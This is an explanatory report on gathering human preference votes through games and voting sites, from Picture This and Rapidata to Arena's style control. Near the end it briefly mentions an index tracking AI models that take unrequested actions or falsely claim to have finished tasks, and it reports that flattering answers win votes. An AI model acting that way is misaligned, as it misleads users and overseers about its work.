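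To stop people from cooperating, the game assigned partners at random. A cheat could get around this by starting several programs at once, hoping that two of them would be paired. Partners could also agree to play again, so two programs that were paired could stay together. Shuffling the images defeats a shared rule such as "click the first image", but not "click the brightest image", because both programs can find the brightest image wherever it appears. The check questions are the main protection against this kind of rule, since the brightest image often won't be the best answer.

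If no human partner joined within a few seconds, Picture This supplied a robot. The ESP Game could replay a recording of an earlier player, but that didn't work in Picture This because the number of images varied. The robot instead chose images based on how often earlier players had picked each one. Robots played in nearly a quarter of rounds. Bennett and colleagues deleted the robots' choices but kept the human partners' choices in their full dataset. In these rounds people earned points for matching past favourites, which may have taught some of them to pick the favourite in later rounds too.

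### How well the votes predicted other votes

Bennett and colleagues compared the 49% agreement rate with the 28% they expected from random clicking, which is one divided by 3.53, the average number of choices in a round. This is slightly too low, because the number of choices varied and rounds with two images are easy to match by luck. Two people who clicked at random from the start would match even more often, about 39% of the time in a long game, because every miss makes the next round easier. The same rule pushes honest pairs towards matching half the time, whether or not their tastes are similar. The number of images a pair reaches is therefore a better sign of real agreement than the share of rounds they match.

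A stricter test is whether one group's votes predict another's. The game ran on two servers, and each registered player always used the same one. Bennett and colleagues trained models on votes from the first server and used them to predict votes on the second. The Bradley-Terry model made about a third as many errors as the search engine's own ranking. When trained on only the first week of votes, it still made fewer than 40% as many. Since extra votes on the same queries soon add little, an organiser who has a week's votes on them would do better to start on new ones.

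Bennett and colleagues also trained a version only on rounds in which the partners had agreed. It did slightly worse, making 34.5% as many errors as the search engine, compared with 33.4% for the version trained on all the votes. This is probably partly because it was trained on only about a fifth of the choices. But votes from disagreements are also informative, because if two players click different images out of five, both may be good, and the votes are evidence that both are better than the other three.

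Discarding disagreements also exaggerates the majority preference on matters of taste, even if no player tries to guess what a partner will choose. Suppose that 60% of players like A, 40% like B, and everyone votes honestly. Two random partners both choose A 36% of the time and both choose B 16% of the time. A's share of the agreed votes is therefore 0.36/0.52, or 69%, and the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores doubles from 0.41 to 0.81.

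This also matters for the headline result, because Bennett and colleagues tested their models only on agreed votes, which they considered more trustworthy. Suppose 60% of the votes on a pair favor A, and the trained model correctly puts A first while the search engine puts B first. Over all votes, the model is wrong 40% of the time and the search engine 60%, so the model makes two thirds as many errors. Over agreed votes, the error rates are 31% and 69%, so the model makes fewer than half as many. If the test had included all votes, the model's errors would probably have come to more than a third of the search engine's.

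Comparing the game's ranking with grades from Microsoft's editors avoids this problem. The editors had graded images for 60 of the queries on a five-point scale, which gave 27,299 pairs of images with different grades. Kendall's tau between the ranking and the grades was 0.67. Tau is usually defined as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which would mean the two agreed on about 84% of pairs. Bennett and colleagues, however, describe it as the share of pairs in the correct order, which would make the agreement 67%. Both figures are far better than chance. The researchers also thought the game's ranking was often right where it differed from the editors, who sometimes didn't know the subject, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

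### Check questions in a war game

GameLabel-10K, Zhou's dataset from Armchair Commander, was collected from players who had no partners. Over three weeks, 188 players made more than 16,000 judgments. About 6,000 of these, more than a third, were on check questions and did not add to the dataset's nearly 10,000 labels. Even so, the estimated cost was $8, or less than a tenth of a cent per label.

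Players judged five pairs at a time. New players started with check questions and got fewer of them as they proved accurate. Those who did badly had to go back to watching adverts permanently. The average player scored 74%, but the average label came from a player who scored 83%, because the worst players soon lost access.

Even 83% is low when one of the two images has nothing to do with the prompt and a coin flip would score 50%. An 83% score is what a player would get by knowing the answer 66% of the time and guessing the other 34%. Some of the errors may have had a different cause, since players struggled with prompts about obscure people and art styles. But if about a third of ordinary votes were also guesses, a true split of 60 to 40 would appear as roughly 57 to 43. An organiser can estimate the true share for A with

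true share = (observed share − g/2) / (1 − g)

where g is the share of guesses, which is twice the error rate on check questions. This correction assumes that people guess as often on ordinary pairs as on easy ones. In fact they may guess more when the choice is hard. Guessing shrinks majorities, while rewards for agreement inflate them, so in a game with both problems the errors can partly cancel and leave a split that looks perfectly believable.

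Some careless players also pass check questions, and some careful players fail them. With five questions and a pass mark of four, someone who clicks at random has a 19% chance of passing, and someone who normally gets 90% right has an 8% chance of failing. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, those chances are 5% and 7%. Zhou doesn't give the pass mark, so readers can't tell how many careful players the screening removed.

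A bigger concern is that the check questions could have taught the players who passed to judge images only by how well they fitted the prompt, since that decided the right answer in every check pair. A player who notices this will look for the alien and the rug and tap whichever picture has both, even if the other is much more beautiful. The opening slideshow encouraged this by asking for the image that best matched the prompt, although Zhou elsewhere describes the task as choosing the higher-quality image. This does no harm to a developer whose image generator misses parts of its prompts, which is one of the problems Zhou hoped to help with. But a model trained on the labels as a record of general taste may make ugly pictures that include every requested object.

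Zhou didn't test for this effect, but an organiser could. They would randomly assign half the players to get check questions like Zhou's and the other half to get pairs in which both images fit the prompt but one has an obvious flaw, such as heavy blurring or a third hand. If the two groups then voted differently on the same ordinary pairs, the check questions would be responsible. The most informative pairs would compare a beautiful picture that misses part of the prompt with a plain one that follows it exactly. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen reduced the problem by hiding the prompt when they asked people which image they preferred.

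Immediate feedback could make the effect stronger. *Train the Spire* (2026) presents an image-labelling card game in which an AI classifier checks each label and immediately rewards or penalises the player. That makes sense when the labels have right answers, but in a preference game players would learn to choose whatever the classifier rewards.

### Rapidata and votes by the million

Rapidata, a company in Zurich, runs Zhou's swap on a much larger scale. Users of other firms' apps can do a short task instead of watching an advert, and AI developers pay for the answers. The fullest published account of how a session works is the paper by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, who work for the company. A session contains up to three tasks and takes 12.5 seconds on average when the question is about preference or plausibility.

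Rapidata's claims about the size of its crowd vary. In 2026 its website gave both over 32 million people and over 10 million, while VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* gave 15 to 20 million. The figures may count different groups, such as everyone who has ever answered and those who are currently active. Rapidata also says that it has access to more than 3,000 apps, that it collects more than 8,000 answers a minute, and that an unnamed image-generation lab orders over 100 million answers a month. Its prices start at $4 per 1,000 answers. In a February press release, Rapidata (2026) announced $8.5 million in seed funding. Its chief executive, Jason Corkill, told VentureBeat that 50% to 60% of users choose the task over the advert, and that a few customers request votes while a model is training and use the answers immediately.

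According to its technical documentation, Rapidata shuffles answer options by default and lets customers add a button for "neither" or "both". When ranking a set of items, it draws half the pairs at random and half from items with similar scores, which is close to the mixture in Picture This. It advises customers to collect 15 to 25 answers per item for subjective questions. The text that accompanies an item can't exceed 400 characters, which is enough for most image prompts but not for a long chatbot conversation.

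Customers can save money by having the system stop collecting votes on a pair once a set number of people agree, but this option suits labels better than preferences. If that number is four and a pair splits people 60 to 40, the first four votes would be identical about 16% of the time, and the record would look unanimous.

Customers can also restrict a job to people who have passed their own check questions. Rapidata's *Custom audiences* recommends making the questions resemble the real task, and warns that a question with a wrong or ambiguous answer screens out good labellers and lets in people who share the mistake. Both recommendations are sound, but they conflict when the task is about taste, because a check question that closely resembles "which image do you prefer?" has no right answer and so selects people who share the customer's taste.

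Rapidata has published one direct test of its accuracy. Teikari (2026), in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, put the same 300 questions to Rapidata's crowd and to people on Prolific, a platform that pays participants by the hour. Each question had a right answer and asked which of two images matched a short text. Prolific's participants were right 98.0% of the time and Rapidata's 91.6%. But Rapidata's answers cost $4 per 1,000, compared with $76 on Prolific, and 5,103 people gave 15,000 answers in about two minutes. The majority of nine Rapidata answers to a question was right 99.9% of the time.

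This is good evidence that a cheap crowd can produce accurate labels, although it comes from the company selling those labels. The result doesn't carry over to preferences, because extra votes can correct a wrong label but can't stop guessing from shifting a 60 to 40 split. An accuracy of 91.6% corresponds to about 17% guessing, which would turn 60 to 40 into 58 to 42. The organiser can correct this small distortion with the formula above.

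Teikari argues that unpaid volunteers have less reason to game the system. They do have a reason to hurry, though, because they want to get back to their app. The five-second wait for fast answers suggests that the company knows this.

### Warning signs in the log

Most careless play shows up in the data if the organiser records enough. Each entry should include the player, when the pair appeared, when the player answered, the position of each option and, in a game with partners, the partner. Zhou stored neither time, and later suggested recording how long players spend on each pair and adding a timer to stop them from answering too soon.

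Very fast answers are the most obvious sign of carelessness. Someone who chooses between two 300-word chatbot answers after four seconds hasn't read them. Speed is harder to interpret with pictures, because people also answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option. Deleting every fast vote would therefore remove many of the strongest preferences. Comparing each player's times on easy and difficult pairs is safer. Attentive people usually slow down when the choice is close, but someone clicking at random has no reason to. The organiser should also expect people to speed up as they go. Thomas and colleagues found that the time per rating fell by about 0.16 seconds with each further rating, which they attributed to fatigue rather than skill.

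For text, the organiser can record what people read as well as how long they took. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an interface that reveals text only as the reader moves the mouse over it, which records the parts of each answer they looked at before choosing. On a phone, a game could instead make players scroll or tap to open each answer. This would slow the game down, so it may be best to use it on only a sample of rounds.

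A player who keeps choosing the same side of the screen is easy to detect if the game shuffles the options. An honest player who judges 40 pairs has about a 1 in 900 chance of choosing the left-hand option 30 times or more. But in a game with 10,000 honest players, around 11 would do so by chance, so the organiser should look for a second sign, such as failed check questions, before removing anybody. The organiser should also look for regular patterns such as left, right, left, right, which a count of left-hand choices won't reveal because the total is even.

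In a game that pairs players, unusually frequent pairings between two accounts can expose collusion. If 200 people are waiting and the game pairs them at random, any two accounts should meet in about one game in 200. If they meet in ten of their first thirty, somebody is probably starting them at the same moment. The organiser should leave games in which the partners chose to play again out of this count, because friends may do that innocently. Another sign is a pair who give the same answers as each other far more often than they do with anyone else, especially if they share wrong answers to check questions.

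None of these signs will catch someone who wants a particular AI model to win, as on Arena, and who reads carefully, passes every check question and answers at a normal speed. An organiser can test the screening by adding some accounts that click at random and some that belong to careful colleagues, then counting how many of each it flags. Flagged votes should stay in the published dataset, marked as flagged, so that a developer can fit the scores with and without them and see whether the ranking changes.

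## What points and leaderboards do to volunteers' answers

Points, ranks and leaderboards affect every player, including the careful ones whom screening would not remove. They could change how many answers people give, how much thought goes into each answer, or which option people choose. Reasonable evidence exists on the first two effects, but very little on the third, which matters most for preference data.

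### More answers, about as good

The clearest experiments come from a group at the University of Basel, who asked people to type words describing the mood of 15 abstract paintings. In *Disassembling Gamification* (2013), Mekler, Tuch and colleagues randomly divided 172 people into four groups. Two groups earned 100 points for every word, although the points did nothing except appear on the screen. One group with points and one without also learned that their words would help computers sort images by emotion and so advance science.

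People typed more words when they earned points. A one-sentence explanation had no effect on the number of words, but it raised the share of sensible ones from about 93% to about 94%. It also led people to type more words about feelings, which were what the task called for. The gain in sensible words is small, though the explanation is easy to add. The gain is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test counted every word as separate evidence even though each person typed dozens.

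The group then tested leaderboards in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* (Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2017), giving 273 people the same paintings. The leaderboard listed four invented rivals, whom a player overtook after 10, 30, 60 and 100 words, so everyone had the same chance of climbing. Other participants saw a progress bar with levels at the same four scores. Two raters judged how well each word fitted its painting, on a scale from 1 to 3.

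| Group | Average words per person | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 54 | 1.44 |
| Points only | 64 | 1.39 |
| Points and levels | 73 | 1.44 |
| Points and leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 |

The leaderboard group typed about 40% more words than the group with no game elements, and the differences in quality were small enough to be due to chance. According to Gamification Research's *Gamification Absolved?* (2014), the Basel researchers had earlier found that game elements improved quality on a cruder measure, the share of nonsensical words such as "the". But across all the groups, people who typed more words tended to type worse ones, so an organiser who rewards quantity should also check quality.

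These results don't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons. Everyone in the Basel study saw the same 15 paintings, so extra effort went into thinking of more words for each. A comparison takes one tap, so a player who wants to climb a leaderboard can only judge more pairs or judge them faster.

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, had 22 people, nearly all of them students paid by the hour, judge how clearly webcams showed Mount Fuji. In some sessions a display showed a leaderboard and the group's progress up a mountain path. In the two most similar sessions, both remote, the typical person worked for 118 minutes with the display and 95 without it. In both, the pace was about 400 labels an hour, and about half the labels matched one researcher's earlier judgments. This fits the Basel results, but it is weak evidence because Bible and colleagues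 did not assign people at random, the session with the display was open for longer, and the other began with repeated server failures.

Points don't always produce more work. All of Us, a large American health study, introduced a points-based interface for its participants. *A Model for Rapid Innovation for Engagement, Enrollment, and Data* reports that new participants completed 4.1 tasks on average, compared with 4.4 among people who had enrolled earlier and had no points. That comparison wasn't randomised. Researchers randomly chose some of the new participants to receive money as well as points, and this group completed 4.8 tasks on average.

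### Whether rewards spoil the fun

Psychologists have long worried that a reward can reduce intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that AI data collectors who rely on outside rewards gradually wear down people's own interest, then have to offer larger rewards and tighten their controls to make up for it. Their main example is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Children who expected a reward for their drawings chose to draw less than the others once the rewards had stopped, and their rewarded drawings were slightly worse.

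The Basel experiments found no such damage. In 2013 points slightly increased people's reported interest in the task, and in 2017 they made no difference. But people took part only once, for about 22 minutes in the 2017 experiment, and nobody checked whether they would carry on without points, which is when the children's loss of interest appeared. An organiser who plans to award points for a month and then stop should therefore try this on a small group first and see how many keep voting.

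*From Players to Participants* (2026), a review of games in the study of cognition, is more optimistic. It argues that game elements help people concentrate, and cites a study in which these elements raised agreement between raters from poor to moderate. That is good news for labels, but when people are giving preferences, higher agreement could mean either that they are paying more attention or that they have started choosing whichever answer seems safe.

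Check questions can help to distinguish better attention from a shift towards the majority's choice. If players guess about a third of the time, as they may have in Armchair Commander, a picture that 60% of them prefer gets about 57% of the votes. If a leaderboard makes players more attentive and guessing falls to 20%, the picture's share should rise to 58%. If it rises to 65% instead, better attention can't fully explain the increase, and some players have probably moved towards the majority.

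### Who keeps playing

Old Weather asked volunteers to copy weather readings from the logbooks of Royal Navy ships. According to an Inside Climate News report from when the project began, volunteers started as cadets and were promoted as they copied more pages. The volunteer who had copied the most pages from a ship's logs became its captain, a rule that Zooniverse (2013), the platform that hosts the project, used to recruit new volunteers. According to *oldWeather1&2*, a summary of the Royal Navy phase, more than 16,000 people worked on the logs of 305 ships and produced about 7 million weather observations. At most 305 volunteers, fewer than 2%, could be captains at any time.

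A 2013 paper by Eveleigh and colleagues studied how volunteers felt about these ranks. *A Game Without Competition is Hardly a Game* (Reeves, West and Simperl, 2018) cites it as evidence that competition can make a task stressful, and that people lose motivation when they can't catch the leader. For example, a newcomer has no realistic chance of becoming captain of a ship whose current captain has copied thousands of pages.

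Old Weather lost labour when such people left, but anyone else who could read the handwriting could copy the same temperature. In a preference collection, other volunteers can't supply the preferences of someone who leaves, and the people at the top of the leaderboard cast a larger share of the remaining votes.

A leaderboard can change which pictures win a vote even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 100 people vote on pairs of pictures, each pair containing one of type A and one of type B. Ten of the people are keen competitors, of whom 30% prefer type A, and 60% of the other 90 prefer type A. If everyone casts ten votes, type A gets 57% of the votes. If the leaderboard leads the competitors to cast 200 votes each while the others still cast ten, type A's share falls to 39%. Screening for cheats would not detect the problem, because every vote is honest and careful.

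Competitions attracted few players in EyeWire, a game in which people trace nerve cells through scans of a mouse's retina. Reeves and colleagues examined a year of its records and found that only 494 of 10,296 active players took part in any of the 143 competitions. Activity rose on competition days even among players who didn't compete, though the researchers couldn't rule out that reminder emails had brought some of them back.

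The type of competition seemed to matter too. On an ordinary day, about 139 players completed 3,504 pieces of tracing. On days with a small contest between teams, about 153 players completed 4,429. On days with a small "marathon", in which everyone worked together to finish one cell within 24 hours, about 147 players completed 6,301. A shared goal may therefore bring in more work than a contest. But Reeves and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, because few pieces in EyeWire have a tracing known for certain to be correct.

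### A shared bias with nothing to win

Volunteers can also give biased answers when there is no prize. Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, asked the public to sort photographs of galaxies by clicking one of six buttons, including one for clockwise spirals and one for anticlockwise spirals. Seen from Earth, about as many spirals should turn one way as the other, but volunteers had cast 2.48 million votes for anticlockwise and 2.27 million for clockwise. Among galaxies on which more than 80% of voters agreed, 18,471 were anticlockwise and 17,100 clockwise, a gap far too large to be chance.

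In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) tested whether an excess of anticlockwise votes reflected the galaxies themselves or a bias among the volunteers. They put 91,303 objects back on the website, each in black and white and in mirror image. Mirroring makes a clockwise spiral look anticlockwise and vice versa, so if there really were more anticlockwise galaxies, the mirrored pictures should have produced more clockwise votes.

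| Version of the pictures | Average share of votes for clockwise | Average share of votes for anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Unmirrored | 5.53% | 6.03% |
| Mirrored | 5.65% | 5.94% |

Anticlockwise led both times, by 0.51 percentage points and then by 0.30. Mirroring reverses a real surplus but leaves the volunteers' bias as it was, so the two can be separated:

bias = (0.51 + 0.30)/2 ≈ 0.40

real surplus = (0.51 − 0.30)/2 ≈ 0.11

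The second number is small enough to be due to chance. In a random sample, Land and colleagues also counted only the galaxies that reached 80% agreement on the same true direction both before and after mirroring, and found 739 for each direction.

Collecting more votes or banning a few bad players would not have removed this bias, because volunteers in general shared it. Land and colleagues tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, but this made little difference. They adjusted their results by classifying a galaxy as clockwise at 78% agreement instead of 80%, a correction they call rather crude.

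The reason for the bias is still unknown, but Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, traced it to how volunteers decided which galaxies were spirals. Volunteers hardly ever disagreed about which way a galaxy turned, but they did disagree about whether it was a spiral, and in doubtful cases they were slightly more likely to call it one if it turned anticlockwise. When a program that ignored direction selected the spirals and people still judged the direction, the surplus of anticlockwise galaxies disappeared. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023) still argues for a real asymmetry, though its statistical support in this dataset is only slightly more than two standard deviations.

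The same thing could happen in a preference game with a tie button. Suppose people who prefer a colourful picture tend to say so, while people who prefer the plainer one tend to press "about the same". If the organiser discards the ties, the colourful picture will appear more popular than it is. Keeping only pairs with strong agreement could have a similar effect.

### Using the mirror test on comparisons

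For any comparison, the organiser can make a second version in which a suspected influence favours the other option. The simplest version swaps the left and right options. For other influences, the organiser has to alter the options themselves.

Suppose that picture A is brighter than picture B and wins 62% of the votes. The organiser edits both pictures so that B is now brighter by the same amount, and A's share falls to 50%. If p1 and p2 are A's shares in the two versions, then

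A's share without the influence = (p1 + p2)/2 = 56%

effect of the influence = (p1 − p2)/2 = 6 percentage points

This assumes that brightness helps both pictures equally. With 400 votes on each version, from different people, the margin of error on the 6 points would be about 3.4 points either way, so a single pair could reveal an effect that large. A few dozen pairs would show whether the effect is common.

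The models' names and the formatting of chatbot answers are easy to swap. Length is harder to change, because padding a short answer or trimming a long one also changes its content. It would be best to have several people rewrite each answer and see whether the results agree.

Both versions should run at the same time, with players assigned at random. Land and colleagues found that volunteers' behaviour changed noticeably from month to month, especially after a newsletter brought in many visitors, so they compared votes on the mirrored pictures with new votes on the unmirrored ones rather than with earlier votes.

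### Place Pulse and the look of a safe street

Place Pulse, a website from the MIT Media Lab, collected preferences the way Galaxy Zoo collected labels. It showed visitors two street views and asked, for example, which place looked safer. Visitors clicked one or called it a tie. Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo described the first version in *The Collaborative Image of the City* (2013). That version used 4,136 pictures from New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg, and 7,872 people cast 208,738 votes.

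The second version was much larger. In *Deep Learning the City* (2016), Dubey and colleagues reported about 1.17 million comparisons by 81,630 volunteers, using 110,988 pictures from 56 cities. The six questions were about which place looked safer, livelier, more boring, wealthier, more depressing or more beautiful. Each picture appeared in only about 21 comparisons, or three or four per question, so a score for any single street would be very imprecise.

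Dubey and colleagues therefore trained an image model on the pairs. The model processed both pictures in the same way and learned to predict which one the volunteer had chosen, so it could apply what it learned from one leafy avenue to another. It correctly predicted nearly three quarters of the safety votes that weren't in its training data. No model could predict every vote, because people disagree about the same pair. If a typical pair splits people 75 to 25, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right 75% of the time.

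A model like this can score streets that no volunteer has judged, which makes it useful for studying whole cities but also spreads any prejudice in the votes to those streets. Most volunteers have never visited most of the 56 cities, so they have to judge by what a photograph shows, such as peeling paint, graffiti or trees. If volunteers think that poor neighbourhoods look dangerous, the model will learn to give them low safety scores. It will still look accurate, because its accuracy is measured by how well it predicts the votes, including the prejudiced ones.

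The volunteers may have been picking up something real when they voted. In the first version, Salesses and colleagues found that perceptions of safety and class were related to the number of homicides in New York's zip codes, even after controlling for income, population, area and age. But a pattern across zip codes is little help in judging one street, and a navigation app that steered people around low-scoring streets could unfairly take customers away from the shops there.

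The mirror test would not reveal this problem if the organiser only flipped the pictures, because a run-down street looks just as run-down in a mirror. It might if the organiser edited only the graffiti or the paintwork. That would show how much those details sway people, but not whether they are right to be swayed. To find that out, the organiser needs outside evidence, such as crime records or residents' views. The scores should also be labelled with what was asked, such as "looks safer to website visitors", which is clumsy but avoids the misleading label "safety".

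### What a mass-market game adds

A commercial game can reach far more people than the 188 who labelled data for Armchair Commander. In Borderlands Science, a puzzle inside the shooting game Borderlands 3, players slide coloured tiles to line up genetic sequences from gut microbes. In 2024 Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues reported that more than 4 million players had solved over 135 million puzzles.

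This success depends on the type of question, because in both games one result can be better than another regardless of taste. A computer can calculate how well the tiles line up, so players who chase a high score are also doing what the scientists want. EyeWire has no instant way to check an answer, but several players trace each piece, and experienced players correct the mistakes.

A game's scoring improves answers to puzzles because a calculation can score them. The organiser can't expect the same improvement for matters of taste, which have no such calculation. A large commercial game would still be valuable for collecting preferences because it has many varied players.

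### Which game elements to use

The safest choice is to explain briefly what the votes are for. The Basel experiment suggests that this slightly improves quality, and it doesn't give players a reason to prefer one option. The explanation should describe the purpose without hinting at the hoped-for result. For example, "Your votes will help an image generator learn what people like" is fine, but "Help us make more realistic pictures" shows players which pictures to choose.

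A shared target, such as 100,000 comparisons by the end of the month, is probably better than a leaderboard. It gives people a sense of progress, and a newcomer's vote counts as much as anyone's. EyeWire's marathons suggest that shared targets can get volunteers to do a lot of work, although nobody has properly tested them for collecting preferences.

Points for taking part are reasonable if they are the same whichever option a volunteer picks and stop after a daily limit of, say, 50 pairs. The limit stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the data and removes most of the benefit of rushing. If players insist on a leaderboard, it could restart every week and count the days each player took part rather than the number of votes. This will annoy some of the keenest players and bring in fewer votes, but for preference data it is usually worth it.

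Whichever game elements the organiser chooses, a random tenth of players should see none of them, so that their votes can serve as a comparison. Detecting a shift from 60% to 55% in the vote on a single pair takes about 1,500 votes in each group, which is more than most pairs will get. The organiser can instead pool many pairs and check, for example, whether players with a leaderboard choose the brighter picture or the longer answer more often than players without one. The organiser should choose these features before looking at the votes, because in a large enough dataset some difference will turn up by chance.

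## Paying users with free AI access for their votes

The best chatbots cost money to use, and several websites offer free access to them as a reward for judgments. A user types a question, reads answers from two AI models and picks the better one. The Pick-a-Pic dataset came from a similar exchange for images. Unlike the players of Armchair Commander, these users want what they are judging. They have a reason to read the answers because they asked the question.

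Arena is the largest of these sites. Two PhD students at Berkeley, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, launched it in 2023 as a side project called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. In November 2026, its homepage invited visitors to sign up for free access to what Arena calls the world's top AI models.

### From a question to a ranking

Arena's central feature is the battle, in which two anonymous models answer the same question side by side. The user votes for one or calls a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Maureen Zhang explains in *LMArena*, a profile of the company, that votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. This stops people from voting for a brand they like.

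Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their battles. One score per model is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Two versions of a model differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but for a developer measuring how much a new version improves on the old one, the two versions' direct battles are a better guide than their scores.

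Arena shows users both answers before they vote, so someone who only wants free AI will read them and leave without voting, or skip the battle and chat with a single model, which Arena also allows. Neither adds a false vote to the data. If Arena withheld the next answer until the user voted, the same person would vote arbitrarily to get it.

### Most conversations carry no vote

In June 2026 Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. At most about 12% of the conversations therefore include a vote, and the share is lower if some include several. Arena has not said how many of the others were chats with a single model, where there was nothing to compare, and how many were battles that the user left without voting.

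Older figures suggest that many users do leave without voting. In April 2025 Arena counted just over 3 million votes from "tens of millions" of battles, which implies that at most about one battle in six received a vote. RepoChat, a smaller Arena service for questions about computer code, had 4,800 votes from 12,000 battles, or 40%, so the share evidently depends on the users and the task.

Missing votes distort the result if people who prefer one answer are more likely to vote than people who prefer the other. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If 15% of those who prefer A vote, compared with 10% of those who prefer B, A gets 69% of the votes. This could easily happen if A delights people and B is merely useful.

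The total has also grown fast. Zhang gives 3.5 million votes as of September 2025. If Arena counted the same way both times, more than 95% of the votes in the June 2026 total came later. Most research on Arena's votes uses the older ones, from a much smaller crowd, and may not describe the people who vote now. The count is also uncertain, since The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the number of evaluations at just over 10 million on the day Angelopoulos announced 82 million votes.

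### A business built on votes

Arena became a company in April 2025. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses its visitors' feedback to analyse how well a customer's model performs. The service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. As The Next Web notes, customers pay for what they use, so the figure reflects a recent rate of sales, not guaranteed income.

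In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), it also released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. A Chinese report on the announcement, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), lists the categories the index covers, which are closer to labels than to preferences: models taking actions nobody requested, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

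The AI developers that Arena ranks are also its customers. Angelopoulos said on the podcast Latent Space that they can't pay to have a model added to the leaderboard or removed from it. A less direct conflict of interest remains, because a developer that buys detailed feedback from Arena's users can learn what they like and build its next model accordingly. Whether users know that their votes are part of a product depends on the terms of use.

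### What the votes respond to

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to tell whether a reply is right. They can tell whether it is clear and friendly and looks thorough, and they may vote on that basis even when they read carefully and want the truth.

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the chatbots' answers in a blind arena modelled on Arena. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Length may not have caused all of those wins, since a better model may also write more.

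Arena tries to separate the two with a method it calls style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in 2024. They added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(sB − sA − γz))

where z measures how much longer answer A is than answer B, and γ measures how much voters favour length. To get z, Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 0.02, whereas 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. A regression then finds the scores and the value of γ that best fit all the votes together. It can tell them apart because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. If it wins more often when it writes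 more, the regression credits some of those wins to length.

The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Huang and colleagues estimated all four from their own votes, in two rounds, and compared them with the values that Arena published in 2024. Converted into percentages, they give the chance that an answer wins against an equally good one when it has more of a feature by one standard deviation, a typical amount for that set of battles:

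| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| List items | 51% | 57% | 56% |
| Headers | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Bold text | 50% | 56% | 50% |

The figures for RSI Arena have margins of error of about four or five points, so the two rounds may not really differ. But lists seem to have mattered more there than on Arena, so an organiser should estimate these effects from its own votes rather than use Arena's figures.

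The correction can be large enough to change a verdict. If model A wins 60% of its battles against model B with answers that are one standard deviation longer, Arena's 2024 value for length reduces the score gap from 0.41 to 0.16. This means A would win only 54% of the time if both wrote answers of the same length. In RSI Arena, the chip maker Nvidia's own version of the chatbot led the agents' best version by 21 points before the correction and by one point after it.

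On Arena itself, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. *VisionArena* (2024) similarly attributes the high rating of InternVL2, then the top open model for questions about images, largely to its style. Since May 2025, Arena's leaderboard has shown the corrected scores by default.

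### What the correction can miss

According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), style control is meant to show what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. But length isn't only a matter of style, because working through a problem step by step, an example Li and colleagues give, makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression may credit some of that improvement to length and so penalise a model for explaining its answers.

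It can also give a model credit for tricks that it doesn't measure. Arena later tested a version that added emojis and tone, with an AI model classifying the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, so flattery may also win votes. In this version's ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, which Arena attributes to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them. A single number for each tone can't account for this, because whether a tone is a fault depends on what the user wanted.

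*What Wins a Vote* (2026), a study of the French voting site compar:IA, therefore warns against reading a corrected score as a measure of skill alone. The score is the preference that remains after removing the effects of measured features, so it may still reflect features that nobody measured. Randomised rewriting, described earlier for brightness and length, would be a better test, and Li and colleagues say they hope to run such trials.

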